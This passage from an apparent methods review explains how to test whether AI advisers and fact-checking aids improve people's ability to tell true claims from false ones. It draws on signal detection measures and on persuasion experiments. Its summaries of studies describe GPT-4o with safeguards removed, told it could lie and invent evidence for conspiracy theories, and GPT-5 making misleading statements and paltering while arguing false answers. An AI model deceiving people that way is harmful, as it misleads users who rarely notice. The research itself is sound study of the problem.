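Here "tool" is 1 for judges who used the tool and 0 for those who didn't, and "truth" is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. The tool changes belief in false claims by b and belief in true claims by b + d, so d is the differential balance. Including each judge's initial belief makes the estimate more precise. The analysis must also account for repeated questions, because a thousand people discussing the same ten questions reveal little about how the tool would perform on other questions.

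### How many people the test needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm, meaning each group that the testers compare:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the change in belief, and δ is the smallest difference between the arms that the testers want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. If σ is 20 points and δ is 3 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 9, or about 700 people per arm.

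A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic. The confidence intervals in the first conspiracy study imply one of about 17 points among people who heard the case for their theory and 24 among those who heard the case against it, if the two groups were about equal in size.

Halving the difference to be detected, from 3 points to 1.5, quadruples the number of people needed, to 2,800 per arm. If testers add separate no-tool groups for true and false claims, all four groups add noise, and detecting a 3-point balance takes about 1,400 people in each, or 5,600 in total. Using each judge's earlier answer as the baseline takes far fewer people, but it assumes that beliefs wouldn't have changed without the tool.

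Yes-or-no outcomes carry less information than a 100-point scale. To tell a success rate of 81% from one of 78%, testers need about 2,800 conversations on each side. If each person discusses several questions, the simple formula no longer applies, and testers can instead simulate the experiment many times using pilot data, as Jones and colleagues did.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

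The three conspiracy experiments had 2,724 American participants in total. After each person described a theory, an AI classifier checked that they sounded unsure about it, and only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 stayed in the study. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for the theory or against it, in a conversation of up to ten messages from the participant. The instructions in the first two experiments allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

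If a fall in belief in a false theory counts as a gain for the truth, the net gain is the size of the fall minus the size of the rise.

| Study | Model | People | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 | −1.6 |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | +1.0 |
| 3 | Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | +6.4 |

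The first study's results varied a good deal by topic. Among the 43 people who discussed the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, belief rose by 19 points after the case for the theory and fell by 26 after the case against it. Among the 56 who discussed election fraud, it rose by 14 or fell by 6, and that fall was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. These groups are too small to show that truth does better on some topics than others, but the variation is a reason to test a general-purpose tool on more than one subject. The choice of participants matters too, because in all three studies the case against a theory worked less well, relative to the case for it, on people generally inclined to believe in conspiracies.

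Participants showed little sign of noticing that the model had misled them. In the first study, their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. They also rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and about equally unbiased in both conditions. Trust was therefore as poor a guide to whether the model was misleading people as the ratings of argument strength were.

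Afterwards the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have misled them. A second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in the first study and 3.2 points below in the second. Costello and colleagues find this encouraging, and it shows that the new beliefs could still be changed.

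This result is weaker evidence that truth wins when people hear both sides. The correction always came last, immediately after the first conversation, and began with an announcement that the first AI had said false things. No group had the reverse order, an honest conversation followed by a misleading "correction". The correction also didn't fully make up for the first conversation. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice the drop among people who were first misled and then corrected.

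### What the accuracy instruction changed

In the third study, the researchers told the model to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", whichever side it was arguing. The AI fact-checker scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. In the second study, which didn't include this instruction, claims for the conspiracies averaged 77 and claims against them averaged 89. With the instruction, the averages were 90 and 91, so individual claims on the two sides were about equally accurate.

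Belief in the conspiracies rose less partly because the model didn't really argue for them in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, more than when the researchers had asked the model to argue against the theory.

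These conversations lower the average considerably. If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall change was a rise of 4.8, then belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. The rise in the second study was 11.9 points, so roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 came from weaker arguments and half from the model changing sides. The paper describes the effect in the remaining conversations as 67% smaller than in the second study. This seems inconsistent with its other figures, since 8 points is about 67% of 11.9, which makes it only a third smaller.

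Costello and colleagues also saw that the theories the model wouldn't defend might be the easiest to debunk. To make a fair comparison, they generated the model's opening reply for the side it hadn't been assigned, and kept only theories it would argue both for and against. Among these, arguing against a theory was 3.2 points more effective than arguing for it, half the 6.4-point difference in the full sample. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1, so even a very small advantage is consistent with the data.

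Both figures are useful to a builder. The 6.4 points describe what happened to people who used this model with this instruction, and the 3.2 points describe how much truth helped when the model would argue either side. A tool that relies on refusals could lose about half its advantage if the builder switches to a model that refuses less often.

The remaining rise in belief is probably due largely to paltering, since an adviser who can't invent evidence can still emphasise suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate, and belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. This suggests paltering, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to accurate conversations. Theories with many true facts to draw on may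 be more plausible, and a few may be partly true.

When advisers are free to lie, they seldom rely on paltering alone. Jones and colleagues had an AI label the tactics in 3,563 conversations where advisers were allowed to say false things. Only 51 contained misleading statements but no outright falsehood. Advisers may therefore rely on paltering mostly when they can't lie. If so, builders who add an accuracy instruction should expect more paltering.

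Paltering is also hard to detect. Two human raters agreed fairly well on which conversations contained false statements (0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less well on which were misleading (0.36). A fact-checker that scores claims one at a time will miss paltering because each claim is true. Measuring what people believe after the conversation avoids this problem, as long as the testers know the right answer.

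### Why similar averages don't prove symmetry

In the first two studies, the difference between the two sides wasn't statistically significant, and Costello and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. But a non-significant result can also mean that the experiment was too imprecise to find a difference. The confidence intervals are more informative. They imply a balance between about −4 and +1 points in the first study and between about −1.6 and +3.6 in the second, so neither study alone excludes a modest advantage for one side.

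The two estimates give stronger evidence when combined. With more weight on the more precise one, the balance is −0.4, with an interval from about −2.2 to 1.4. A large average advantage in either direction is therefore unlikely for these models, instructions and participants. A builder who wants to claim that a tool is symmetric should run an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance what difference would be negligible, say 3 points in either direction, and then showing that the whole interval lies within that range.

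Even a perfect equivalence result would not show that AI persuades people equally well of true and false claims in general. In these experiments, the model argued either for or against a doubtful theory, and the true side was almost always the one saying that something didn't happen. Saying that a secret plot exists may have advantages unrelated to truth. Participants reported learning more new information from the case for the conspiracy (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14), and a story about a plot offers more to learn than a denial of one.

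To separate truth from novelty, testers could add real conspiracies that many people are unsure about, such as the CIA's secret drug experiments in the 1950s. They would have the model argue for and against both the real and the imaginary ones. If people are more open to claims that a plot exists, the model should be persuasive when it argues for either kind. If truth matters, it should be more persuasive when it argues for the real ones.

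The choice of participants may also have hidden a truth advantage. Costello and colleagues kept only people who were unsure, which is good experimental practice because it gave both sides the same starting point. But unsure people often know little that would help them spot a bad argument, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that truth has almost no advantage among such people.

### Questions with known answers

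In each of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered all the questions, rated their confidence, and then got advice on five of them. An AI adviser had up to five minutes to argue for its assigned answer. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if the participant chose that answer afterwards.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was the one they had been least sure about, and the AI always disagreed with them on it. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, it again made no difference on the last question whether the AI argued for the truth or a falsehood.

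The third experiment (420 students) replaced the last question with one that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence. The AI now always argued for the wrong answer, and it still changed the minds of 42% of those it talked to, compared with 17% of those given only a hint.

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, which most participants felt sure about, advisers did better when arguing for the truth. Humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Taken alone, GPT-5's 15-point difference between true and false answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

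No single experiment had enough conversations to give a clear answer, so Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments. They left out the questions in the middle of each session, because an adviser that has always been right may persuade people through its reputation, regardless of how good its current argument is. In the remaining 677 conversations where an AI disagreed with the participant, it persuaded the participant 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

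Almost all of that gap came from people who were confident to begin with. In the fitted model, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% against people with the right answer, but only from 83% to 77% against people with the wrong answer. A likely explanation is that people who are confidently right often have a good reason for their answer, while the reasons of people who are confidently wrong tend not to hold up when discussed.

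This pattern came from an exploratory analysis, and nobody assigned confidence at random, so confident people may have differed in other ways. But it explains why the preregistered tests in the first two experiments, which used the questions people were least sure about, found nothing. It also makes the 81% and 71% hard to apply to any particular tool, because the gap depends on how many confident judges the testers include. In the initial survey, people gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People usually consult an AI about things they don't know, so the gap for a tool's real users may be closer to 1 point.

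The results for bare hints suggest that the advantage of right answers depends on discussion. In the early questions of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong. If the right answers had simply looked more plausible once pointed out, the hints should have favoured them too. A tool that displays a verdict without reasons may therefore lack the advantage that a conversational version would have.

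### Advisers who give up

Part of the measured truth advantage came from AI advisers conceding when they had to defend a false answer. They conceded in 8% of those conversations, and in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true answer. When the participant had disagreed at the outset, the AI's success rate was 71% if it held its position and 8% if it conceded. The sourdough question accounted for 48% of all AI concessions.

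Only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations included a concession, but removing them moved the overall truth advantage from statistically significant to just short of it (p = 0.053). The advantage itself changed less than this suggests, since the success rate for false answers rose only from 71% to 73% and the rate for true answers stayed at 81%. Jones and colleagues treat the smaller advantage as a lower bound because removing all concessions probably removes too much. An adviser may concede because the other person has found the flaw in the argument, and such cases are a legitimate part of the truth advantage. The link between confidence and the truth advantage became somewhat stronger without the concessions.

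How often advisers concede depends on the model and the length of the session. When defending false answers, they conceded in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones, so a test with longer sessions could show a larger truth advantage from the same tool. GPT-4.5 gave the advice in the first three experiments. GPT-5 replaced it in the fourth and didn't concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the questions that were hardest to defend, but that explains only part of the change. On comparable questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations where it argued for false answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A builder who measured a truth advantage with the older model couldn't assume that it would remain after an upgrade.

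Human advisers were less persuasive than AI ones overall, and their success seemed to depend more on whether the claim was true. Their 32-point truth advantage was about twice GPT-5's, although the experiment was too small to show that the two differed. Humans did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time. They may have found it hard to argue convincingly for something they thought was wrong, and a language model doesn't obviously have the same difficulty. If so, a builder who tests with human volunteers in place of an AI advocate will overestimate the advantage true claims have when an AI is the advocate.

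### Track records and feedback

A matched-claims test can also go wrong if the judges learn from it whom to trust. In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer to each question. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people on the last question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

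People noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser said it made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed its advice just as readily. In the third experiment, people without feedback resisted false answers more than true ones in the early questions, but didn't become more wary of the adviser that kept giving false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

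The experiments may understate how much people learn in ordinary life. People who are usually right can recognise a good adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. The researchers may have removed this cue by arranging for participants to be wrong on half of the early questions and for the adviser to disagree with them on half. Participants also had only five short conversations and no money at stake. Even so, testers should save the right answers for the end, because revealing them after every claim gives judges help that most users of a reasoning tool will never get.

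### What can create or hide a truth advantage

Refusals and concessions can create a truth advantage that has little to do with how people weigh evidence. They accounted for about half of the gap in the third conspiracy study and a smaller part of the gap on questions with known answers. Such an advantage can also come from confident judges, false claims that quick arithmetic refutes, and feedback that teaches judges to distrust a deceptive tool.

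Another possibility is that the AI argues better for whichever answer it would have given anyway. Capable models usually get questions like these right when nobody tells them what to argue, so the true answer and the model's own answer were nearly always the same in these experiments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects for AI advisers. Their human advisers argued for the truth about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%), which is somewhat reassuring. To check this for an AI, testers would need questions that the model gets wrong, where an advantage that comes from truth should remain and one that comes from the model's own leanings should reverse. The distinction matters most for a tool whose builder has trained it to favour one side of a dispute.

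Other flaws, such as unsure judges and small samples, can hide a real advantage. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 78% with false ones on the final questions that Jones and colleagues pooled, but those 387 conversations were far too few to detect a 3-point difference.

Limited room for belief to rise can distort results even more. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants moved 53 points towards the AI's answer when they initially disagreed with it, and 8 points away when they already agreed. A tool that favours truth could therefore easily appear to favour falsehood if its builder tests it on well-known truths and obscure falsehoods. This is the easiest confound to prevent, because testers can measure judges' beliefs before choosing the claims.

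## Measuring what users can tell apart, not how far they are persuaded

A matched-claims test measures how far a tool moves people's beliefs, but builders of fact-checking assistants and similar aids usually want to improve their users' discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

A rise in suspicion can look like a rise in discernment. In an invented example, people without a tool accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. When they are given an assistant that attaches the same warning, "this claim may be missing context", to everything they read, they accept 50% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones.

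If the builder tests only false claims and measures persuasion, the assistant looks excellent because belief in those claims has fallen by about half. Accuracy again depends on the mix of claims, rising from 69% to 84% if every claim is false and falling from 69% to 67% if half are true. Discernment hasn't changed, since the warning gave people no clue about which claims were true. Only response bias has changed, which is people's general tendency to call claims true or false regardless of whether they are true.

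Signal detection theory, which Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates discernment from response bias. It starts from the hit rate, which here is the share of true claims that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, the share of false claims that they accept. From these it calculates two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

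c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, d′, measures discernment. The second, c, measures response bias, and is positive when people lean towards calling claims false. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(16%) is about −1. Without the assistant, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and c is 0. With it, d′ is 0 − (−1), which is still 1, and c is 0.5.

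### Why a test needs true claims as well as false ones

Many studies of misinformation have asked people only about false claims. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue against this from four premises:

1. People should hold beliefs, and share content, that are as accurate as possible.
2. Rejecting a true claim makes beliefs less accurate, just as accepting a false one does. Someone who rejects true reports that a vaccine works may well end up believing that it doesn't.
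3. People meet far more true news than false news, so general suspicion falls mostly on true news.
4. A test with only false claims can't distinguish people who spot falsehoods from people who distrust everything.

They conclude that testers should use a mix of true and false claims and make discernment the main outcome. Discernment is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The differential balance is the tool's effect on this gap compared with a control group.

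Guay and colleagues ask testers to examine true and false claims separately, because quite different effects can produce the same gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. When they reanalysed seven studies, they found that some interventions reduced belief in true headlines as much as in false ones, and so did not improve discernment.

Subtracting one average from the other gives true and false claims equal weight. Guay and colleagues let researchers choose other weights if they preregister them. Researchers shouldn't choose the weights after seeing the data, because the choice can turn a loss into a gain. The blanket warning, for example, lowered acceptance of true claims by 19 points and of false claims by 15, a net loss of 4 with equal weights. If the builder decides that false beliefs matter one and a half times as much, the result becomes a gain of 3.5.

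The first premise is a value judgement, and Guay and colleagues accept that some people have other aims, such as reducing belief in false news regardless of the effect on belief in true news. A builder can legitimately have that aim, but it isn't the same as favouring truth.

### How people's use of the rating scale distorts the gap

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, agree that a test needs both true and false claims but object to measuring discernment by the gap between the two average ratings. Higham moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He lowered his marks without changing his mind about which essays were good. People who rate headlines can also lower their ratings without changing their minds about which headlines are true,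 and this changes the gap as well as the averages.

To show this, Higham and colleagues model someone who rates headlines from 1 (false) to 7 (true). How true each headline seems to the person varies, forming one bell curve for true headlines and another for false ones, with the centres one standard deviation apart. That distance is the person's discernment. The person turns impressions into ratings by setting six cut-offs, giving a 1 to anything below the lowest and a 7 to anything above the highest. Higham and colleagues then move the cut-offs while keeping discernment fixed.

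| Use of the scale | Average for true | Average for false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale, no bias | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| Leaning towards low ratings | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no bias | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

A researcher who compared the first row with the third would conclude that discernment had more than doubled. The cause becomes clear when the ratings in the first row are split at each cut-off in turn, counting everything at or above it as "true":

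| Counts as "true" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 6 or above | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.136 |
| 5 or above | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.341 |
| 4 or above | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| 3 or above | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.136 |
| 2 or above | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.022 |

On any seven-point scale, the six differences add up to the gap in average ratings. Here they add up to 0.998, which differs from the gap only by rounding. A difference is large when its cut-off is near the middle, between the two bell curves, and close to zero when its cut-off is at either extreme. Someone who gives mostly 1s and 7s has placed all six cut-offs near the middle, so all six differences are large.

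Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under a curve (AUC), which depends much less on where the cut-offs fall. The curve plots the hit rates against the false-alarm rates, with the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) added, and bows above the diagonal when people do better than chance. The AUC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when discernment is perfect. It is also the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

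To calculate the area, testers join the points with straight lines and add up the strips underneath. Each strip's area is its width, the step in the false-alarm rate, multiplied by its average height. Between "5 or above" and "4 or above", for example, the width is 0.500 − 0.159 = 0.341 and the average height is (0.500 + 0.841) / 2 = 0.671, so the area is 0.229. The seven strips, from left to right, are:

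0.000 + 0.002 + 0.045 + 0.229 + 0.310 + 0.134 + 0.023 = 0.743

The straight lines slightly underestimate the area under the curve, which is exactly 0.760 for two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. Across the three ways of using the scale, AUC varied by only 0.019, while the gap in average ratings varied by 1.183.

AUC loses this advantage if people can answer only "true" or "false". The curve then has a single point between the corners, and the area is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. The blanket warning would lower the area from 0.69 to 0.67, even though discernment stayed the same. Testers who use AUC therefore need to collect answers on a graded scale.

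The choice of measure also affects real results. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed judges on persuasion strategies common in false claims. One judge was the language model GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated American adults. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false, the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims widened from 1.61 to 2.06 points. But AUC stayed at about 0.81 to 0.82, so the model seems to have spread its ratings further apart without ranking the claims any better.

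With 749 people as judges, the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing, including the reminder, widened the gap by 0.23 points, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.39). But it raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant (p = 0.047). Guo and colleagues had preregistered the gap as their main outcome, so they reported no significant average improvement.

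AUC can't replace the separate results for true and false claims, because response bias also affects what people believe. Suppose very trusting people, who accept 93% of true claims and 69% of false ones, receive the blanket warning and become as cautious as the original group was at the start (69% and 31%). Their discernment doesn't change, but their accuracy on an evenly mixed test rises from 62% to 69%. The differential balance is +14 points, compared with −4 in the original group. A positive balance can therefore come from correcting excessive trust, and a builder who measures only the balance could wrongly expect the same benefit among people who are already cautious.

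### The dispute over inoculation games

Researchers have seriously disagreed about how to measure the effects of online games meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation. In *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, the player gathers followers by spreading falsehoods with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The designers hoped that practising these techniques would help players recognise them elsewhere. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it.

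Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They measured discernment with AUC and response bias with an index called B″D, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The index runs from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false). The blanket warning would raise it from 0 to 0.68. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false.

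Higham and colleagues later found a case where the two ways of measuring discernment led to different conclusions. In a study of 1,216 *Bad News* players, ratings of false posts fell more than ratings of true ones, which the original researchers interpreted as better discernment. But AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, while B″D rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

"No improvement" may be too strong a summary of the 2023 reanalysis. AUC rose in seven of the eight groups that played the games and stayed level in the other. A simple average of the published figures gives a rise of 0.02 for players and almost none for the five control groups. A gain that small would be hard to detect in most of the studies. The shift towards suspicion is much clearer, with B″D up by about 0.15 among players and 0.04 in the control groups. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that a shift in B″D doesn't show whether people were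 using the scale more strictly or all news seemed less true to them. The second would be a real loss of belief in true news.

Researchers who work on inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, including some that used videos rather than games. It found that both formats improved discernment and that neither made people more suspicious in general.

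Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data come from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the false headlines in these experiments shared obvious, unrealistic signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. He also cites an independent study, by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

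*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up one of the strongest results in the game's favour, which came from a study of 1,002 people in India. Everyone had rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. The follow-up used the same headlines but swapped the sets for half of its 150 Indian participants. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and response bias didn't change significantly either.

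This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Each person rated only two true and six false headlines at a time, so a single unusual headline could change the result. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of one person's AUC is then about 0.23, roughly the spread Seabrooke and colleagues saw between people. On the evidence so far, the games may improve discernment slightly, and it is unclear whether they also spread distrust.

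Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the games may teach the wrong cues, because reputable newspapers also use polarising language. An AI highlighter that marks loaded language could have the same problem. Training that covers only the signs of falsehood can also backfire. When Guo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and left out the reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false, the briefing lowered the model's belief in true claims but not in false ones. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), most attempts to make language models resist misinformation changed their response bias more than their discernment. A builder who uses models as judges therefore needs true claims in the test too.

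### Doubting claims from the other side

A single measure of response bias can hide two biases that cancel out. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, distinguish three reasons people accept false claims. People may be poor at telling true from false (low truth sensitivity, the paper's term for discernment), they may accept claims too readily in general (a low threshold), or they may accept claims that suit their existing views more readily than others (myside bias). Gawronski and colleagues measure truth sensitivity with d′ and the threshold with c. For myside bias, they calculate c separately for claims that suit a person's views and claims that don't, then subtract the first from the second.

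Suppose people start by accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, whether or not the claims suit their views. They then use an AI assistant that flatters them. Among claims that suit their views, they now accept 84% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Among the other claims, they accept 50% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones. Across all claims, they accept 67% of the true ones and 33% of the false ones, almost the same as before, so a builder who reported only these overall figures would miss the assistant's main effect. Myside bias has risen from 0 to 1, because c is now −0.5 for claims that suit their views and 0.5 for the others.

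Testers need true and false claims on each side of a dispute to detect such an effect. The original studies of inoculation games didn't vary which side the claims favoured, and Gawronski and colleagues warn that the games could have increased myside bias without anyone noticing. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* did separate the claims by side. People trained to judge accuracy got better at recognising false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but showed no such gain on false statements that supported action.

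What people share can also differ from what they judge to be true. In a study of American partisans that Gawronski and colleagues describe, participants were good at judging whether political information was true, but when asked what they would share, they chose true and false items about equally often. They were more reluctant to share items than to call them true, but this caution didn't make their choices more accurate. Myside bias was strong in both tasks. A builder who expects a tool to improve what people share should therefore measure sharing separately.

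The three causes also seem to have different origins. People who think more reflectively have higher truth sensitivity but not less myside bias. People who are more confident in their own views have more myside bias, but their truth sensitivity is not lower. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* and recommend finding out which of the three leads people to accept false claims before investigating why it occurs. An assistant that explains evidence well may therefore do little for users whose main problem is myside bias.

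### People err towards doubting true news

Testers who leave out true claims also miss many of the mistakes that a tool could correct. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

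Pfänder and Altay measured how far each rating was from the correct end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, before weighting for sample size, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so the average error was 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. A test that used only false claims would miss slightly more than half of the possible improvement. It would miss an even larger share in daily life, where most news is true.

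People were too sceptical of news that went against their politics (by 0.58 standard deviations) but not clearly biased about news that suited them. They told true from false about equally well for both kinds of news. An assistant that tells everyone to be more careful could therefore worsen the larger problem, excessive doubt, by encouraging people to dismiss even more of the other side's true claims.

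These results depend on how researchers choose the news. Nearly all the studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites, and those stories may be easier to recognise as false than everyday falsehoods. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their participants were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. A builder can't assume that a tool's users are too sceptical or too trusting, and should measure this on the kind of claims those users will meet.

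### A protocol for testing discernment

A builder could test a tool's effect on discernment as follows.

1. Collect at least 20 true and 20 false claims for each person to judge, drawn at random from a larger pool of claims like those that users will meet. For an AUC of 0.75, this cuts the sampling error for each person from the 0.23 of the *Bad News* test to about 0.08. On disputed subjects, half of the true claims and half of the false ones should favour each side. If people judge claims before and after using the tool, use different claims each time and swap the two sets for half of the people.

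2. Randomly assign people to use the tool or to join a control group that sees the same claims and background material, for the same length of time, without the tool's assessment. Seabrooke and colleagues criticise the common practice of having the control group play *Tetris*, because it differs from the training in too many ways. A third group could get the blanket warning. If the tool doesn't raise AUC more than the warning does, it may only be making people suspicious.

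3. Ask whether each claim is true or false, and then whether the person is guessing, fairly sure or certain. Together, the answers form a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", which is enough to draw the curve. The confidence ratings also show whether the tool leaves people more certain of their mistakes. Ask how familiar each subject was, too. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims and by only 0.04 on familiar ones.

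4. Preregister AUC as the main outcome, along with the weights for true and false claims and the largest acceptable fall in belief in true ones. Guo and colleagues set that limit at 0.3 standard deviations and showed that their briefings stayed within it. They had about 150 people in each group, and their result implies that reliably detecting a rise of 0.04 in AUC would take about 330. Report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and c as well, and calculate c separately for each side of a dispute.

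5. Test everyone again a few weeks later on new claims, with a randomly chosen half of the tool group using the tool and the other half working without it. If only those who still have the tool do better than the control group, they depend on it and haven't learned to judge claims for themselves. If people without it have lost the gain in AUC but still call more claims false than the control group does, the tool's only lasting effect is suspicion.

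## What discernment tests have found about AI aids

Few experiments on AI aids follow such a full protocol, but several have had people judge true and false claims with and without help from a language model. Some of these aids improved discernment and at least one didn't, depending largely on how often the aid was right and how often its users noticed when it was wrong.

Suppose an aid is right about a share p of the claims. Its users' accuracy is then:

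Accuracy with the aid = p × R + (1 − p) × W

R is how often users judge correctly when the aid is right, and W is how often they do so when it is wrong. Users who always follow the aid have an R of 1 and a W of 0, so they are as accurate as the aid. A low W indicates over-reliance, or following the aid when it is wrong. If half of the claims are true, a 10-point rise in accuracy widens the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by 20 points.

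### Fact-checks of headlines

The experiment with the newest model tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with live web search, on 705 American adults. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* by restricting the outlets each could search and telling it which outlook to reflect. In the first of two studies, participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, then questioned a chatbot about each one and rated it again. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot leaned away from the participant's politics. The lean mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, because a correct verdict on these raised trust less when the chatbot was distant too.

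Wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust significantly. The study compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation, so it can't show how much the ratings would have changed if people had reconsidered the headline without the conversation.

An earlier experiment with a much weaker model did have a separate control group. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines, half true and half false. Some people saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click to reveal it, some saw fact-checks written by humans, and the control group saw only the headlines. Each participant said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it.

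Among people who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, belief discernment fell by 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10.0 to 0.9. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. They increased belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones.

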